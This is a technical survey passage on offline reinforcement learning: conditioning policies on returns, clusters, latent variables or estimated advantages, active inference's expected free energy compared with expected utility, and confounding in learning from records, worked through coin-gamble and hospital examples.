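Paster and colleagues give every trajectory a label, which could be its return, its final state or the group it belongs to. A model learns the behaviour policy's action probabilities given the history and the label, and at run time the user requests a label z. They call z *consistently achievable* if every trajectory the agent then produces has that label. Their theorem says that, for a label that occurs in the data and a perfectly trained model, z is consistently achievable if and only if, at every step,

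P(next state | history, action, label = z) = P(next state | history, action)

In other words, knowing the label must not help anyone predict what the environment will do next.

The "if" half follows from writing a trajectory's probability as a product of policy factors and dynamics factors. Training makes the policy factors match those of the trajectories labelled z. Under the condition, the posterior dynamics equal the true ones, so the dynamics factors also match without being held fixed separately. The agent therefore reproduces the distribution of those trajectories, all of which have the label z.

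The "only if" half is too strong. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms at random. Both doors give a return of 1 in the first room, but only the left door does in the second. If the behaviour policy picks doors at random, conditioning on a return of 1 raises the probability of the first room from 1/2 to 2/3. Yet the agent gets 1 every time, because it learns to take the left door in the second room. A goal is achievable as long as conditioning on it does not rule out any outcome that could follow the agent's actions. The stricter condition is still useful for forecasting. When it holds and the states record the rewards, the average return of the trajectories labelled z equals the average return the agent will get when it requests z.

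In the gambling environment with one sure action and two losing gambles, the return violates the condition, because a return of 1 after a gamble reveals that the gamble won. Grouping the trajectories by action satisfies the condition. Each group contains wins and losses at their true rates, and only the sure action's group has an average return of 1, so an agent that requests an *average* of 1 always takes the sure action. In the running gamble, the two groups average 0.6 and 0.5, so neither averages 1.

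### ESPER

In longer episodes, grouping by the full sequence of actions can fail, because when an agent reacts to chance events, its actions carry information about them. Paster and colleagues therefore train neural networks to find suitable groups, using a three-phase method called ESPER.

The first phase is adversarial clustering. One network assigns each trajectory to a cluster, another predicts the agent's actions from the state and the cluster, and a third predicts the next state from the history, the action and the cluster. Training adjusts the clusters to minimize

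−β₁ × log P(action | state, cluster) + β₂ × log P(next state | history, action, cluster)

where β₁ and β₂ are positive weights. The first term favours clusters that show how the agent behaved, and the second penalizes clusters that help to predict the environment. Meanwhile, the network that predicts the next state keeps improving, so it can exploit any information about luck that remains in the clusters. Without the first term, a single cluster for everything would be a perfect solution.

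In the second phase, a network learns the average return of each cluster. In the third, a policy learns to predict actions as in the Decision Transformer, but from the cluster's average return instead of the actual return. The table shows each method's best average return, out of a maximum of 1.

| Task | ESPER | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 1.0 | −0.02 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
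| 2048 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The Connect Four opponent plays perfectly, except that 20% of the time it fails to block the rightmost column. Half the data come from an agent that plays only in that column, so a recorded win can reflect either sound play or a gamble on the opponent's mistake. Return conditioning doesn't distinguish the two. Its score fell from 0.80 to 0.24 when a simpler network replaced the transformer, while ESPER still scored 0.99. The Decision Transformer's lead over CQL in this game is therefore weak evidence for return conditioning itself. ESPER's lead over CQL in 2048 is also uncertain, because it is only slightly more than one standard deviation across three training runs.

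In a deterministic environment, each trajectory can have its own cluster, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning. On nine deterministic locomotion datasets, ESPER averaged 64.2, compared with 62.7 for the Decision Transformer and 63.8 for CQL.

A cluster's average return is a value function for a whole way of acting. ESPER learns it from complete returns, without the step-by-step backups that CQL uses, but the average is only meaningful if the cluster contains lucky and unlucky outcomes in the proportions that chance produces. If the clustering splits the tosses in the running gamble into one group with 70% wins and another with 30%, the first group's average is 0.7. A user who requests the highest average then gets an agent that always gambles and earns 0.5 on average. Any group with more than 60% wins would lead to the same wrong choice.

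Paster and colleagues trained agents with different settings on their gambling environment and found that agents performed worse when their clusters helped to predict the next state. Paster and colleagues also warn that adversarial training is sensitive to its settings and may fail if the dynamics are hard to model.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) points out further weaknesses in ESPER, which checks whether clusters predict states but not whether they predict rewards, so it can miss luck that affects only the reward. ESPER also merges clusters with the same average return, even if the behavior in them is very different.

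They also found that an early version of the theorem wrongly included policies that see only the current state. In their counterexample, the agent chooses 0 or 1 twice in a deterministic environment. One cluster contains the sequences 00 and 11, and the other contains 01 and 10. An agent that remembers its first choice can stay in the requested cluster, but one that forgets it ends up in the wrong cluster half the time. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require memory, though they report that policies without memory work well in practice.

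### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues replace the clusters with a *latent variable* z, a list of numbers that a network computes from the episode's future. The policy learns to predict actions from the history and z, under a constraint on *mutual information* (MI). This is the average KL divergence between what one would predict about a quantity when one knows z and when one doesn't. At every step, the method requires

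MI(reward; z | history, action) = 0

MI(next state; z | history, action) = 0

So z can describe what the agent will do, but it can't improve a prediction of how the environment will respond. In practice, this constraint is implemented as a penalty. A separate network learns to distinguish the reward and next state that occurred from random ones, using z as an input, and the penalty grows with how much z helps.

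Earlier methods instead limited the total information that z carries about the future. Yang and colleagues argue that no such limit works well, because a strict one also removes information about the agent's actions, while a loose one still allows z to carry information about luck.

Because z has no obvious meaning, the user can't just request a good value. At run time, the program samples many values of z that are likely given the starting state, estimates the expected return V(z) for each, and runs the policy with the best one. In the running gamble example, z could encode the action alone, so V(z) would be 0.6 for safe and 0.5 for risky, and the agent would play safe. Yang and colleagues prove that V(z) equals the policy's true expected return if the constraint holds exactly, the data reflect the real environment and training is perfect. The equality also holds for policies without memory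 if the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

The first experiment in Dichotomy of Control uses the earlier problem in which no target return gives a good policy, because the behaviour policy takes the good action too rarely. With 1,000 recorded choices, return conditioning favoured neither action, as the theory predicts, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result at every setting tested.

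In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a slippery grid. For each setting, Yang and colleagues collected 100 episodes from a trained agent and made some of its actions random. With 30% random actions, their method, Dichotomy of Control, performed similarly to the Decision Transformer and the method that limits all information. With 50%, it did best at every level of slipperiness. With 70%, it still performed reasonably well, while the other two were barely better than plain imitation.

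Yang and colleagues also added noise to the actions of simulated robots. Dichotomy of Control generally beat the Decision Transformer, with a clearer advantage on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid. None of these comparisons includes a method that learns action values, so they show only that the constraint improves imitation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still can't stitch together parts of different trajectories.

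V(z) is also a value function for a whole way of acting, and here the program picks the z with the highest estimate. Luck can then affect the choice again through estimation errors. Suppose 100 values of z describe different ways of gambling, each with a true expected return of 0.5. If each estimate comes from 25 episodes that return 0 or 1, the standard error is 0.1, so the highest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.75 on average. The agent would then choose that gamble over a guaranteed return of 0.6.

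### Conditioning on an estimated advantage

Another way to remove luck is to label individual actions by their advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). Q averages over chance, so an action gets the same label whether its toss wins or loses. In the running gamble, the advantage is +0.05 for the safe action and −0.05 for the risky one. After one round, conditioning on a positive advantage always picks the safe action and earns 0.6, whereas conditioning on a faithful success label earns 0.555. In Russo's example with a hundred actions, only the good action beats the average of 0.504, so its share rises from 1% to 100% in one round.

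This method again requires the full action-value function, Q. Someone who knew Q exactly could choose the best action. Conditioning stays closer to the original policy, because it keeps all the above-average actions in their original proportions.

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove a more general result. Let the new policy be

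π(a | s) ∝ π0(a | s) × f(A(s, a))

where A is the advantage for π0, and f is bounded, never negative and never decreasing. Then the new policy's expected return is at least as high as π0's. The proof uses Chebyshev's sum inequality. If two quantities both rise with a third, the average of their product is at least the product of their averages. Since f(A) and Q both rise with the advantage, weighting actions by f(A) cannot lower the average Q at any state.

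The faithful label is the case where f(A) = A + V. The theorem also covers an exponential of the advantage, but not an exponential of each sampled return.

*Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar change to planning as inference, replacing the exponential of the reward in the optimality variable with an S-shaped function of the advantage. In the two-step version of the gamble, conditioning on such variables would leave the odds of the coin toss unchanged, because the agent has no choices left after the toss and so the advantage is zero whether it won or lost.

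### Classifier-free guidance

Frans and colleagues use their result to adjust a policy after training. Their policies are *diffusion models*, which generate an action by starting with random noise and refining it in small steps. *Classifier-free guidance*, a technique also used in image generation, trains a single network to work with or without a label. At run time, the program multiplies the difference between the two outputs by a weight w. Ideally, this samples actions from a distribution proportional to

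π0(a | s) × [π(a | s, good) / π0(a | s)]^w

The ratio in brackets, the posterior divided by the prior, ranks actions by success rate. A weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. With a faithful label and a single decision, a weight of k has the same effect as k rounds of conditioning, so a weight of 26 would make the safe action 99% likely in the running gamble.

This ratio can also replace an explicit value function. If the label is a goal the agent later reached, the ratio is proportional to the action's Q-value for that goal. Frans and colleagues therefore train only an imitation policy, with and without the goal as an input. In the earlier example with two goals and actions that work 60% of the time, ordinary conditioning gives a success rate of 0.52. With a weight of 3, the policy would take the matching action 77% of the time, raising the success rate to 0.554.

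A weight of 3 gave a higher average success rate than a weight of 1 on 17 of 24 simulated goal-reaching tasks, a lower rate on three and the same rate on four. The rate rose from 4% to 30% in one large maze, and from 13% to 37% in a task of moving a cube using camera images. The theorem guarantees improvement only over imitation without a goal, so it doesn't rule out the losses that can come from pooling data for different goals.

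Frans and colleagues also tested a version with a learned value function on 17 robotics and navigation tasks, labelling each action by whether its estimated advantage was at least zero. This version had the highest or joint highest average score on 13 of them. Higher weights sometimes helped, but the theorem doesn't explain that part of the gain. The weight is an exponent on f, which is either 0 or 1 here, so changing it should have no effect.

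Very high weights can also hurt. In the goal-reaching experiments, performance sometimes fell when the weight exceeded a certain value, probably because the policy moved too far from the data. High weights also amplify luck in small samples. Suppose the gamble in the running example has a second coin toss that the behaviour policy tried only twice in 1,000 episodes, winning both times. If that policy takes the two original actions equally often, ordinary conditioning gives the new toss a probability of 0.4%. A weight of 11 would raise that to about 49%, although two wins in a row happen by chance a quarter of the time.

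Another option is to adjust each generated action in the direction that increases its estimated Q. Frans and colleagues avoid this because it can lead to unfamiliar actions where the estimate is badly wrong. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) uses such adjustments but keeps the adjusted actions close to what the original model would probably generate.

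### Advantage labels on real robots

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has applied advantage conditioning to physical tasks. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that turns camera images and a text instruction into robot movements. Its method, RECAP, alternates between collecting episodes and retraining the model on all the data so far.

Each step before the end has a reward of −1, and failure has a large extra penalty. A value function learns from complete episodes to predict the remaining return, which for a successful episode is minus the number of steps left. To estimate an action's advantage, the program adds the rewards over the next several steps to the value predicted after them, then subtracts the value predicted before them. If the result exceeds a threshold for that task, the model receives the text "Advantage: positive" as an input while learning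 the action. Otherwise, it receives "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive. At run time, the model receives the positive label. *ExToken* (2026) notes that the labels let the model learn from poor episodes as well as good ones.

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. It more than doubled successful completions per hour on varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Part of these gains may come from the human corrections, but two experiments didn't use any. In one, two rounds of 300 episodes raised the rate of folding T-shirts and shorts by 50%. In the other, two rounds of 600 episodes taught the robot to fold a shirt with the collar facing up in 97% of attempts, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed.

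On the T-shirts and shorts, RECAP also did much better than advantage-weighted regression and a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, when all three used the same data. Advantage-weighted regression imitates each action with a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage. Box assembly, however, became slower after the first round before its speed doubled after the second. The theorem rules out a loss only when the advantages are exact and the model represents the new policy perfectly.

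RECAP learns V but not Q, so it estimates an action's advantage from what followed it in a single episode. The value function averages over later luck, but luck in the next few steps still affects the label. In the running example, a winning toss has an estimated advantage of 0.45, a losing toss −0.55, and the safe action 0.05. With a threshold of 0, the safe action is always labeled positive and the risky action is labeled positive half the time, so the new policy chooses the safe action two thirds of the time. With a threshold of 0.1, only winning tosses are labeled positive, so the new policy always gambles.

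More data wouldn't fix this, because the problem is how the label treats chance. Amin and colleagues make the policy more selective by raising the threshold rather than relying on high guidance weights, which can make the robot's movements too aggressive. But a higher threshold can also favour lucky actions. Their experiments don't vary the amount of chance, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

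A method that estimates Q by averaging over many outcomes avoids this problem, but its estimate can still be wrong. With 25 recorded tosses, there is an 11% chance of at least 16 wins, which would put the risky action's estimated value at 0.64 or more. The advantage labels would then switch, and the agent would always gamble. With a faithful success label, 16 wins would raise the risky action's share only to about 52%. An advantage label can therefore improve a policy much faster than a success label, but a small error in the estimate can also make the policy much worse.

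Testing each new policy before the next round can catch such errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that methods like RECAP allow this because they collect data in batches. It recommends measuring results on the physical robot as well as in a learned simulator, since a policy may exploit the simulator's errors, making its expected return look higher than it is.

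## Whether active inference's expected free energy is an expected utility

The methods so far describe success with a reward, a label or a requested return. *Active inference*, a theory of perception and action from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, describes it with a probability distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes an agent wants. In perception, the agent has a model p(o, s) of observations o and hidden states s, and adjusts its belief q(s) to minimize the *variational free energy*, the average of log q(s) − log p(o, s) under q. This quantity is never below −log p(o), the *surprise* of the observation. To choose actions, the agent has to judge observations it hasn't made yet, so it minimizes a related quantity, the *expected free energy*. A "policy" in this literature is usually a fixed sequence of actions, which this section calls a plan.

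### Two forms of expected free energy

Let q(s) and q(o) be the states and observations that the agent predicts under a plan, and let C(o) be its preferred distribution over observations. One standard form of the expected free energy is

G = −E[log C(o)] − E[KL(q(s | o) ‖ q(s))]

The first term is the expected surprise under the preferences, which is low when the plan leads to preferred outcomes. The second subtracts the *information gain*, the average amount by which the observations will change the agent's beliefs about the states. The other form is

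G = KL(q(o) ‖ C(o)) + E[entropy of p(o | s)]

The first term is the *risk*, the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. The second is the *ambiguity*, which measures how noisy the observations are once the state is known.

The two forms are equal because the information gain is the entropy of q(o) minus the ambiguity. Substituting this into the first form gives the second. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) includes a proof. The equality assumes that q(s | o) is the exact Bayesian posterior and that the preferences concern observations. If inference is approximate, extra terms appear, which Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) write out in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*.

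Some papers instead define risk over states, which can change its value. Suppose an agent can be in one of two states, and its sensor identifies the state correctly 80% of the time. The agent's preferences give the first state a probability of 0.9, and a plan leads to each state half the time. The risk is 0.51 over states but 0.13 over the corresponding observations. The difference disappears when the agent observes the state directly.

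### The argument that it is an expected utility

An expected utility averages a utility u(x) over the outcomes x, and u(x) can't depend on their probabilities. One could argue as follows that expected free energy has this form, up to its sign:

- The preferences can encode any reward, by making C(x) proportional to exp(λ × return).
- The logarithm of C is then λ × return minus a constant, so it can serve as a utility. The plan with the highest expected log-preference also has the highest expected return.
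- An agent that minimizes expected free energy maximizes expected log-preference.

The first two claims are correct if the predictions use the true dynamics. The last is false in general because it leaves out the information gain. It holds only if every available plan has the same information gain, or if the differences are too small to change the ranking.

The theory's defenders don't make this mistake. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) describes expected utility as what remains of the expected free energy after removing the ambiguity and the information-seeking part.

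### The gamble with preferred outcomes

The possible payoffs in the running gamble are 0, 0.6 and 1. With λ = 5, preferences proportional to exp(5 × payoff) assign these payoffs probabilities of 0.6%, 11.9% and 87.6%. The agent sees its payoff exactly, so the ambiguity term is zero.

| | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise under the preferences | 2.13 | 2.63 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.69 |
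| Expected free energy | 2.13 | 1.94 |

Lower numbers are better in the first and last rows. Expected return and expected log-preference both favour the safe action, but expected free energy favours the risky one. The information gain of log 2, or 0.69, comes from seeing how a fair coin landed. The agent can't use this information because the episode is over and the next toss will be independent.

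The standard scheme gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G) and then picks the most probable action, which here is the risky one. An agent that sampled from these probabilities would toss the coin 55% of the time. Adding trajectory entropy to the reward gives the same share, because the two calculations are identical when the agent observes everything.

### Why no utility function fits

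An expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so the value of a fair coin toss between two outcomes must be halfway between their values. With the preferences above, a certain payoff of 0 has an expected free energy of 5.13 and a certain payoff of 1 has 0.13. The halfway point is 2.63, but the expected free energy of the toss is 1.94. The difference comes from the entropy of the predicted outcomes, which is zero when either payoff is certain and positive when both are possible, so it can't be linear in the probabilities.

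Choosing a different utility function wouldn't turn expected free energy into an expected utility. Suppose a third action is to flip a fair coin to decide between the safe action and the risky one. Its expected free energy is 1.34, lower (and so better) than that of either action alone. Under expected utility, a lottery between two options can never be better than both of them.

Expected free energy can still be written as an expected utility if the agent's final beliefs count as part of the outcome and the information is about something the agent can't influence, such as a fixed but unknown property of the environment. The prior belief is then the same for every plan, so the information gain is the average of a fixed function of the final belief. This doesn't work in the gamble, because the plan determines how predictable the payoff is. The agent ends up certain that it received 0.6 whether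 it chose the safe action directly or reached it through the third action, but the surprise of learning this is log 2 higher in the second case, and so is the "utility".

The ranking can also depend on details that don't matter to the agent. Suppose the safe payoff arrives in a red or a blue envelope at random, and the agent's list of outcomes includes the colour. The safe action then also gains log 2 of entropy and becomes the better choice again. Adding an irrelevant detail to the description of an outcome never changes an expected utility.

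### A different kind of attraction to chance

Dividing by λ and dropping the constant expresses the expected free energy in units of payoff. When the agent observes everything, the value of an action is

mean return + (1/λ) × entropy of the outcomes

The table compares this with the log-expectation value from exact inference. The safe action is worth 0.6 throughout.

| λ | Risky action, exact inference | Risky action, expected free energy |
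|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | 1.193 |
| 5 | 0.863 | 0.639 |
| 10 | 0.931 | 0.569 |
| 50 | 0.986 | 0.514 |

Raising λ shifts exact inference towards the gamble but active inference away from it. Above a λ of about 6.9, the bonus is less than 0.1, the amount by which the safe action's mean exceeds the risky action's, so the safe action has the lower expected free energy.

Exact inference and expected free energy also respond differently to rare large losses. For an action that returns 1 with probability 0.99 and −100 otherwise, exact inference with λ = 1 gives a value of 0.99, as before. Expected free energy gives 0.046, close to the true mean of −0.01, because the loss counts in full and the entropy bonus is small. The bonus depends on how unpredictable the outcome is, not on the size of the payoffs, so a coin toss between 0.49 and 0.51 gets the same bonus as one between 0 and 1.

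"Risk" is therefore a confusing name for the divergence term. Da Costa and colleagues associate minimizing it with risk-averse decisions, but in the gamble at λ = 5, minimizing it leads the agent to choose a coin toss over a sure payoff that is higher than the toss's mean.

### When it does maximize reward

Da Costa and colleagues prove that expected free energy can reproduce reward maximization if the agent knows the dynamics and the rewards. As λ grows without limit, the plans that minimize expected free energy are among those with the highest expected return. If several plans tie for the highest return, the agent picks the one with the greatest entropy of future states. They also prove a similar result for agents that can't observe the full state but do exact inference.

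This agrees with the gamble, where the agent chooses the safe action for any λ above 6.9, but their verbal explanation is less reliable. They describe the agent in this limit as choosing the plan that puts the most probability on the reward-maximizing states. Only the risky action can reach the highest payoff, so an agent fitting that description would choose it at every λ, whereas their proof correctly implies that the agent chooses the safe action.

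The preference for high entropy has been described as keeping options open, but this is true only in some cases, such as staying near the middle of a maze. If the safe action had a reward of 0.5, it would tie with the coin toss on expected return. The agent would then choose the toss for its higher entropy, even though tossing the coin leaves it with no options.

A large λ is also not enough when the agent must plan more than one step ahead. The standard scheme sums exp(−G) over all plans that begin with a given action, and each plan fixes its later actions in advance. In the earlier two-room example, each plan sets the door before the agent sees the room, so for large λ the agent takes the safe 0.6.

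*Sophisticated inference*, a later version of active inference, works backwards from the last step and assumes that the agent will minimize expected free energy in whatever state it reaches. It would enter the rooms. Da Costa and colleagues prove that sophisticated inference maximizes expected return over any finite number of steps as λ grows without limit. They predict from their theorems that it will vastly outperform the standard scheme on most reward tasks, but in practice people usually run it with approximate inference.

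They also question whether reward maximization is the right standard. People explore and keep their options open, and gathering information often leads to more reward later. This is a reasonable argument for active inference as a model of human behaviour. It doesn't justify the choice in the gamble, where the agent already knows the odds and has no later decisions.

### Where the information term comes from

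Supporters often present the information term as a consequence of minimizing free energy in the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) dispute this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* They take the formula for variational free energy and average it over future observations, which gives the *free energy of the future*. With p̃ for a model that includes the agent's preferences, the two quantities are

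free energy of the future = E[log q(s | o) − log p̃(o, s)]

expected free energy = E[log q(s) − log p̃(o, s)]

The free energy of the future uses the belief after the observation, as variational free energy does, and the expected free energy uses the belief before it. The difference between them is exactly the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the expected free energy includes this term by construction and that the term doesn't follow from variational inference.

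Their argument also concerns bounds. Variational free energy is useful partly because it is never below the surprise, so lowering it limits how large the surprise can be. The free energy of the future is likewise never below the expected surprise. But with exact inference, expected free energy is below the expected surprise by the information gain, so an agent can reduce it while expected surprise rises. In the gamble, switching from safe to risky lowers the expected free energy by 0.19 but raises the expected surprise by 0.5.

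This is a strong objection to the claimed derivation. The further claim that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration depends on how the model encodes preferences. If the preferences are a distribution over observations and inference is exact, the penalty for information cancels out and the free energy of the future equals the expected surprise. Its values in the gamble are then 2.13 and 2.63, so the more natural extension of free energy is the expected utility. The penalty remains if the preferences enter through the likelihood p̃(o | s).

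*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) repeats the argument that a free energy for the future should be both a divergence and a bound, as the variational free energy is. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) also derives the expected value of the variational free energy and contrasts it with what the literature calls expected free energy.

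Millidge and colleagues propose replacing the expected free energy with the *free energy of the expected future*, the KL divergence between the agent's predicted and desired joint distributions over states and observations. It keeps the information gain and has a clearer rationale, but it drops the penalty for ambiguity, so an agent no longer has that reason to avoid noisy observations. In the gamble the two quantities are equal, so the agent would still toss the coin at λ = 5.

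### Matching a distribution or seeking its peak

Millidge, Seth and Buckley trace the exploration to a choice between two objectives. An *evidence objective* maximizes the expected log-preference, while a *divergence objective* minimizes KL(q(o) ‖ C(o)), which is the same as maximizing the expected log-preference plus the entropy of the predicted outcomes. An agent with an evidence objective aims for the peak of its preferred distribution, whereas one with a divergence objective tries to reproduce the whole distribution, including the outcomes it likes less. The two objectives agree when the preferences are sharply peaked, which corresponds to a large λ. With exact inference, expected free energy is the divergence objective plus the ambiguity.

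A divergence objective may explain *probability matching*. In experiments where one option gives a reward 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about 10% of the time, although always choosing the better one would earn more.

The explanation works only for particular preferences. Someone who picks the better option 90% of the time gets a reward in 82% of trials (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the outcome is whether a reward arrives, minimizing the divergence produces this behaviour only in someone whose preferred distribution assigns a probability of 0.82 to getting a reward. If that probability were 0.9 or more, minimizing the divergence would lead them to always choose the better option.

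The contrast with control as inference has a similar origin. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) point out that control as inference leaves the model of the world unbiased and encodes goals as a likelihood, using separate optimality variables, whereas active inference encodes them as a prior in the model's predictions about observations. Converting one into the other with Bayes' rule introduces a factor that becomes an information gain inside the KL divergence. They show that a version of active inference with its goals in the likelihood has the same objective as control as inference with observed states.

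They also note that active inference with observed states is equivalent to KL control. The objectives match, but in the KL control problems described earlier, the agent could change the odds, and the divergence penalized it for doing so. In the running gamble, the coin stays fair, so the same formula rewards the agent for randomness it can't control.

### Active inference as inference with entropy corrections

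Recent work returns to variational inference by a different route. It starts with the ordinary variational free energy of a model that includes preferences, then adds entropy terms until the result matches expected free energy. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* presents such a correction alongside those for other types of inference. Write H(x | y) for the average entropy of x given y, θ for unknown properties of the environment, and s' for the next state. The correction at each step is

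H(o | s, θ) − H(s' | s, a)

The agent minimizes the total, so the first term penalizes ambiguous observations and the second rewards unpredictable transitions. The computation the method needs grows with the square of the number of states, but it doesn't grow exponentially with planning length, as it would if the whole plan were treated at once. Some parts of the proposed algorithm had no known functional form.

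*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, from June 2026, revises the correction to

2 × H(o | s, θ) − H(s' | s, a) − H(o | s)

The revised version also rewards *novelty*, the information that observations give about θ. The paper argues that this correction isn't enough for planning, because the agent would still treat its own later actions as uncertain. It therefore adds H(a | s), the correction that turns marginal inference into planning inference.

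These entropy corrections don't turn expected free energy into an expected utility. They can even bring back optimism, because the objective lets the believed dynamics vary along with the policy. In the gamble at λ = 5, minimizing the objective raises the believed chance of winning the coin flip to 92%. The risky action then has a value of 0.67 and the safe one 2.13, where lower is better. With the odds held at their true values, the same formula gives the risky action 1.94, its ordinary expected free energy. Raising λ doesn't help, because when the odds can vary, the risky action scores better than the safe one at every λ.

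The paper also equates planning inference with maximizing expected reward. That holds when the predictions follow the true dynamics, but not for the risk-seeking version described earlier. The paper's appendix does note that different values of λ correspond to different attitudes to risk.

### When the information is useful

The experiments in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* show what the information terms are useful for. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid with hidden holes and can switch on a much sharper sensor. In RockSample, the agent can check rocks of unknown quality before collecting them, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold using noisy clues about nearby dangers. The results are averages over 1,000 episodes.

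| Corrections used | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning and transition entropy | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| All corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The terms that concern observations make the largest difference. In RockSample, only the agent with all the corrections checks any rocks, and it collects 98.7% of the good ones. The others go straight to the exit. An earlier algorithm without the novelty term matched the full method in Frozen Lake, where the better sensor stays on and so reduces ambiguity. In the other two tasks, it did no better than planning alone. The full method has no guarantee of convergence and requires tuning one setting by hand for each environment.

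An expected-return maximizer that foresees how a reading will change its later choices already has a reason to check a rock, so these gains don't show that an agent needs an information bonus to earn more reward. In the earlier ten-round gamble with an unknown but fixed payoff, such an agent tries the risky action once without any bonus. The planners in these experiments keep their beliefs about the environment fixed while they plan, so they can't foresee the benefit of learning about it, and the novelty term makes up for this. No planner in the comparison updates its beliefs within the plan, so we can't tell how close the bonus comes to the true value of the information.

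## The difference between observing an action and choosing it

In the earlier sections, luck meant chance that acts after the agent has chosen. It can make a bad bet look good in one episode, but over many episodes each action's recorded success rate approaches its true one. This no longer holds under *confounding*, where something hidden from the learner influences both the action and the outcome. An action can then be correlated with success without causing it, and more episodes of the same kind don't correct its recorded success rate.

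### A doctor who sees more than the model

Half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of a disease and the other half have a mild form. The doctor can tell which form each patient has but doesn't record it. She treats 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Mild patients survive 95% of the time with treatment and 90% without it. For severe patients, the rates are 60% and 30%, so treatment helps both groups.

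She treats 500 of 1,000 patients. On average, 317.5 of the treated patients and 420 of the untreated patients survive, so the recorded survival rate is 63.5% with treatment and 84% without it. The rate is lower with treatment because most of the patients she treats are severe cases.

Suppose a developer trains a model on these records, with severity left out, and conditions it on survival. Treated patients make up 317.5 of the 737.5 survivors, so the model treats 43% of patients. It treats severe and mild cases at the same rate, and 67.5% of all patients survive.

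| Policy | Share treated | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 50% | 73.75% |
| Copy her overall rate, blind to severity | 50% | 68.75% |
| Condition on survival, blind to severity | 43% | 67.5% |
| Take the action with the better record, blind to severity | 0% | 60% |
| Condition on survival, seeing severity | 53% | 74.5% |
| Treat everyone | 100% | 77.5% |

Conditioning does worse here than blind imitation. Dividing the posterior by the prior and taking the best action turned conditioning into maximizing in the example with two nearly equal arms, but here it leads to the worst policy in the table. A better success label wouldn't help, because survival is already an accurate one.

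Russo's improvement guarantee doesn't apply here, because the doctor's choices depend on severity as well as on the recorded state. If the state includes severity, the guarantee holds, and conditioning on success beats the doctor by about one percentage point. Adding the episode's history to the state also restores the guarantee if the demonstrators differ only in their habits, but not if they know something about the patient that the history doesn't contain.

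### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference between observing an action and choosing it. The probability of one patient's record has three factors:

P(severity) × P(action | severity) × P(outcome | severity, action)

Observing that a patient got treatment leaves all three in place, so the treatment is evidence of severity. *Intervening*, written do(treat), deletes the middle factor, because the doctor's reasons no longer determine the action. The two survival rates for treatment are

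P(survive | treat) = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.635

P(survive | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775

For no treatment they are 0.84 and 0.60, so the order reverses.

The second calculation uses facts about severity that the records lack. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) explains that the effect of an intervention is part of the causal model, not the observed distribution. At a second hospital, all patients could be alike, with 63.5% surviving if treated and 84% if not. Its records would look the same as the first hospital's, but the best policy there would be to treat no one. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) calls an effect *identifiable* if every causal model with the same graph and the same observed distribution gives the same value for it.

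The records do limit what the survival rate could be under each policy. If the hospital treated everyone, the half that the doctor would have treated anyway would survive at 63.5%, and the other half could survive at any rate from 0 to 100%. Overall survival would be between 31.75% and 81.75%. If it treated no one, overall survival would be between 42% and 92%. These ranges, known as *Manski bounds*, overlap, so we can't tell from the records which policy is better. Choosing the policy with the higher lower bound would mean treating no one, which is the wrong choice in the first hospital.

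Pessimism of this kind works better when the records contain a safe alternative. In *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026) train agents on demonstrations from someone who can see hazards the agent can't. In one task, a short path runs beside lava, and a hidden wind sometimes makes stepping forward deadly. The demonstrator waits for good wind, so recorded forward steps almost never end badly. A standard method that learns which actions tend to precede the goal took the short path and succeeded 51% of the time. Their method assumes a bad outcome wherever the agent might move but the demonstrator might have waited. It always took the longer, safe path and succeeded 92% of the time.

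In a second task, the short path crosses three swamp cells, each of which traps the agent with probability 0.3. The standard method succeeded 34.7% of the time, close to the 34.3% (0.7³) chance of crossing all three without being trapped. The pessimistic method took the detour and always succeeded. Both mazes suit pessimism because the demonstrations include a route without hidden hazards. In a third task, the pessimistic method also learned from forced crossings that overrode the demonstrator's decision to wait, so its lead there, 81.5% against 62.9%, is partly due to interventional data.

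### Taking one's own actions as evidence

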